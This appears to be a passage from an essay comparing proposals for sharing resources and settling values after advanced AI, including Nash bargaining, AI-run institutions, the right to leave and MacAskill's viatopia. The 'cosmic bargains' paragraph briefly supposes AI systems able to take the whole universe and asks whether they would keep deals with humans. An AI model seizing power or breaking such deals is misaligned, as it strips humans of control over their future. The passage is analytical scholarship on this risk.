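Protecting shares doesn't settle how groups should divide the gains when they trade. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), use the Nash bargaining solution, which Davidad also proposed. For two parties whose no-agreement outcome is *d*, it selects the available outcome *x*, at least as good as *d* for both, that maximises

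> (*u*_A(*x*) − *u*_A(*d*)) × (*u*_B(*x*) − *u*_B(*d*)).

Kaczmarek and his co-authors take *d* to be the outcome if each party spends its own share as it likes. In the galaxy example, where A mainly wants the home galaxy and B values all 100 equally, the formula determines how much A may demand.

| Outcome | A's score | B's score | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 90 | 10 | 0 |
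| A gets the home galaxy, B the other 99 | 99 | 99 | 9 × 89 = 801 |
| A gets the home galaxy and keeps 80 others | 99.8 | 19 | 9.8 × 9 ≈ 88 |

No other division gives a product higher than 801, so the formula selects the first deal. A group gains nothing by claiming that its values matter ten times as much as it first said, because that multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged.

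Nash's formula doesn't always give equal gains. When A and B hold 90 and 10 units and have a joint use worth 70% to each, they can gain 4 points each by sharing 20 units. Under Nash's formula they share about 24 units instead, so A gains 2.9 points and B gains 6.7. Each unit beyond the first 20 lowers A's gain by 0.3 points and raises B's by 0.7.

The result depends heavily on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had earlier treated a person's moral theories as parties to a negotiation. In one option they consider, if there is no deal, a lottery weighted by the person's confidence in each theory picks the one that decides. Lloyd objects that this penalises caution. In his example, a cautious theory with 60% of the donor's confidence gets only half the money.

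The effect on a small group could be much worse. If B's utility is the square root of its share of a total of 100 units, a 10% chance of everything is worth only as much to B as 1 unit for certain, so B would accept any offer above 1 unit. If B instead starts with 10 units, it can refuse any offer below 10, however cautious it is. This gives a minority a strong reason to prefer shares to a lottery as the starting point.

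But ownership doesn't remove the kind of leverage that Cederborg's fanatics had. Suppose B's favourite use of a unit lowers A's score by 50 points, and B also has a harmless use that is worth 90% as much to B. Without a deal, B spends its 10 units on its favourite use, and A scores 90 − (10 × 50) = −410. Nash's formula then gives B all 100 units to spend harmlessly. B scores 90 and A scores 0, which counts as a large improvement for both compared with no deal. To avoid this, a society would have to restrict what groups may do with their shares before the bargaining started, and the formula could not supply those restrictions.

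The result also depends on which decisions the parties negotiate together. Kaczmarek and colleagues repeat an example from Cotton-Barratt and Greaves about Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. One of her moral theories gives most weight to where the money goes, and the other to not killing. If she considers the choices together, she follows each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight. If she settles them separately, no such trade is possible. Similarly, A and B would never reach their deal if they negotiated over one galaxy at a time.

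Lloyd's solution is to let the parties make contracts about all their later choices at once. This is right in principle, but the parties would have to foresee those choices. He admits that his theory is complicated and leaves the search for a simpler procedure that roughly matches it to later work.

### Aims that many views could share

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask, without proposing a formula, how the arrival of AI far more capable than humans should shift the policies that people already favour. An egalitarian and a libertarian favour different policies, but both may have reasons to shift them in the same direction.

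One such reason is that everyone would face the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who had never heard of AI would face it too, so Bostrom and his co-authors think fairness entitles her to part of the benefits. Compensation would be useless to her if a disaster killed her. On this argument, her claim doesn't depend on how much she owns or what she values.

They also think rapid change could concentrate wealth and power or reshuffle them in one of two ways. The first keeps everyone's expected wealth the same, like a lottery in which richer people hold more tickets. If group A has 90% of the wealth and group B has 10%, A would have a 90% chance of getting everything and B a 10% chance. Neither group's expected share would change, but today's mix would be gone. In the second, everybody swaps places with someone at random. The poor gain on average, but people who want to help the poor usually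 want less inequality, not a few poor people trading places with the rich. Anyone who dislikes such upheavals, whether on principle or because they expect to lose, has a reason to favour continuity.

Bostrom and his co-authors also argue that people who don't yet know who will win have reason to agree to share. They apply this to power as well as wealth, since most people would rather be sure of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives. They therefore favour guaranteeing everyone some control over their own circumstances as well as a share of the gains.

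Economic growth would make the guarantees cheap. They calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, even slight concern for something can be enough to protect it. Someone who cares mainly about people's wish to eat meat, and only a little about animals, might allow factory farming in a poor society but would discourage it in a rich enough one. Someone who doesn't care about animals at all wouldn't discourage it at any level of wealth. This is encouraging for groups whose values are satiable, but less so for a group like B, whose linear values received nothing with a weight of 0.1.

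The aims can conflict. Continuity protects people who are rich today, while compensation for risk is owed to everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors want power to remain widely spread, but they also want somebody to be able to impose order if a failure of coordination would otherwise destroy humanity. They don't rank these aims, so their paper gives no way to decide who should lose when the aims conflict. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the list because it is unclear what proportion of the key aims it covers.

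Bostrom and his co-authors say that their list is incomplete and that concrete policies need further work. A fixed ranking would also have removed the neutrality that lets people with different politics accept the list. Omitting the ranking is reasonable for a first discussion, but a settlement meant to last would need one.

### Institutions that can enforce any settlement

The AI-run institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe for Forethought could enforce any of these settlements. The three mention goals such as making all major decisions democratically, revering a particular religion, and always doing what a certain group of people would have wanted. Such an institution would give A everything for as long as it lasted if its founders told it to maximise the weighted sum, or keep the division at 90 and 10 if they told it to protect shares.

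The founders also decide whose interests count and who may be made worse off. The institution would need the backing of most of the world's powers, so a group like A, with 90% of the resources, might be able to set it up alone. Whether B was included would then depend on A.

The institution could interpret its goals by consulting whole stored minds instead of a written text. These could be copies of human minds or AI systems built for the purpose, and the institution would ask them what they thought of each new situation. B's supporters would have good reason to insist that some of those minds were theirs.

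The founders could leave a way for values to change, since an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. For example, its constitution could be amendable only if A and B both agreed. The founders could also allow no change. If the institution's AI systems began to doubt its founding principles, it could alter their design or keep the troubling arguments away from them. In the extreme, it could halt all philosophy. It could even halt technological progress to avoid situations its values didn't cover, though it might then be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

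Forethought recognises that an institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole long-term potential. It also points out that democracy and humane values may not survive in the long run without some stability. Both points are right, but the second supports protecting the procedures through which people can change their minds much more than it supports protecting particular values.

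Lock-in may also happen without such an institution, even in a society that declined to choose a settlement. Forethought suggests that values might settle on their own if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying of old age, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well.

### The right to leave

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also describes liberal proposals in which groups live by their own values and anyone may leave. These proposals protect the right to leave but not the size of each group, so B's members could gradually move to A's communities, taking their resources with them, without anyone breaking a rule. Liberals of this kind accept everyone freely converging on one way of life but object if competition forces people to conform. It may be hard to tell which has happened.

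The right needs an enforcer that can overrule any community and that nobody is free to leave. Like Meadowcroft's right of exit, it is also of little use without somewhere to go. Forethought gives its dominant institution the power to stop others from settling uninhabited parts of space, so a society could not easily combine that institution with a full right of exit. According to the survey, ordinary liberal states also have an authority that people can't escape, and this is probably not fatal, but the problem would be harder if the enforcer were far more capable than the people it was meant to protect.

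The survey also covers "cosmic bargains", in which humans accept a limited part of the universe and leave the rest to AI systems that could have taken all of it. This resembles Shulman and Bostrom's plan to give humans a tiny share of vast resources, except that humans would be the weaker side. People would need to read an AI's mind to know whether it will keep its word, but if they could do that, they could probably build an AI that shares their values and needs no bargain. A powerful AI might still keep its promise to show other powerful agents that it honours its deals, but nobody knows how likely that is.

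### Putting off the decision

MacAskill would rather not settle the mix of values yet. He calls a society a "viatopia" if it is on course for a near-best future but hasn't committed to a particular one. Such a society would keep options open and give people time to think, which is also the purpose of his long reflection.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions could expire after a set period, for example 20 years, unless people renewed them. If AI had greatly sped up the pace of events, they could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

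The founders of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, used temporary terms successfully. They began with interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

He would also delay the division of space, because almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. New laws could require international agreement before anyone claims those resources or travels that far. A and B could then put off their dispute about distant galaxies, as long as neither could seize them in the meantime. Even the solar system's unclaimed resources could give one country a billion times the energy Earth receives from sunlight, enough to dominate the others without a war.

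Lloyd's example of goods X, Y and Z gives one way to estimate how much it is worth giving up to wait. If the person compromises on Y, she scores 900 by each theory's standard. If she learned which theory was true, she could score 1,000 by that theory's standard, so it would be worth sacrificing up to 100 to find out. Lloyd notes that both imaginary owners would vote to make that sacrifice, since each is certain of being proved right. Opposed groups may support a long reflection for the same reason. That would make it easier to start, but the result would disappoint one of the groups, which might then try to back out.

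Expiry dates are risky for minorities. Suppose a law guarantees B its 10 units for 20 years and can be renewed only with A's support. After 20 years, B's protection depends on A's goodwill. The society could let the guarantee continue if the groups fail to agree, but then it isn't really temporary. Whatever happens when a law lapses is also what happens if the next negotiation fails, so setting that default partly makes the choice that MacAskill wants to postpone.

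The survey describes a version of MacAskill's lock-in paradox, in which making the world safe enough for a long reflection may require irreversible decisions about world government or space. It also raises the question of who would declare the reflection finished. According to another Forethought essay, some deals are possible only before people know who will win, so waiting could rule them out.

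However, MacAskill does want some commitments made early. He argues that the United States should promise to share power and benefits from advanced AI, because 80% of a very large total is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. This suggests that groups could sensibly agree now on guarantees that protect whoever turns out to be weaker, and leave open the questions that further thought might answer. MacAskill warns that he has not examined his suggestions in depth and that some may prove harmful.

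### The proposals side by side

The table adds Drexler's and Armstrong's proposals. "Lose" means to end up worse off than now, by the values people hold today, unless the table gives another baseline.

| Proposal | What is fixed | Who counts | May anyone lose? | How may values change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's CEV | The starting procedure | Living humans, and perhaps others | Yes | Through an AI's forecast of people's reflection |
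| Shares with trade, after Lloyd | Each view's right to a share that matches its support | Everyone whose view receives a share | Not by trading, but others' spending may harm them | Freely, and shares follow support |
| Nash bargaining, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues | The formula and the no-agreement outcome | The parties to the deal | No party falls below the no-agreement outcome, but outsiders may lose | The formula doesn't say |
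| Shared policy aims, from Bostrom and colleagues | Nothing, since the aims only shift existing policies | Everyone who faces the risk | Yes | The aims allow many kinds of change |
| AI-run institutions, from Forethought | Whatever the founders choose | Whomever the founders include | Depends on the founders | Only by routes the founders leave open |
| The right to leave | The right and its enforcer | Anyone able to leave | Yes | By free choice |
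| Viatopia and temporary laws | As little as possible, for a limited time | Left open | Yes, especially when a law lapses | Through reflection and debate |
| Drexler's Paretotopia | Roughly, everyone's present welfare as a floor | A wide range of people and groups | Almost no one | Left open |
| Armstrong's method | One person's present preferences | One person at first, with others left for later | Yes | As that person's meta-preferences allow |
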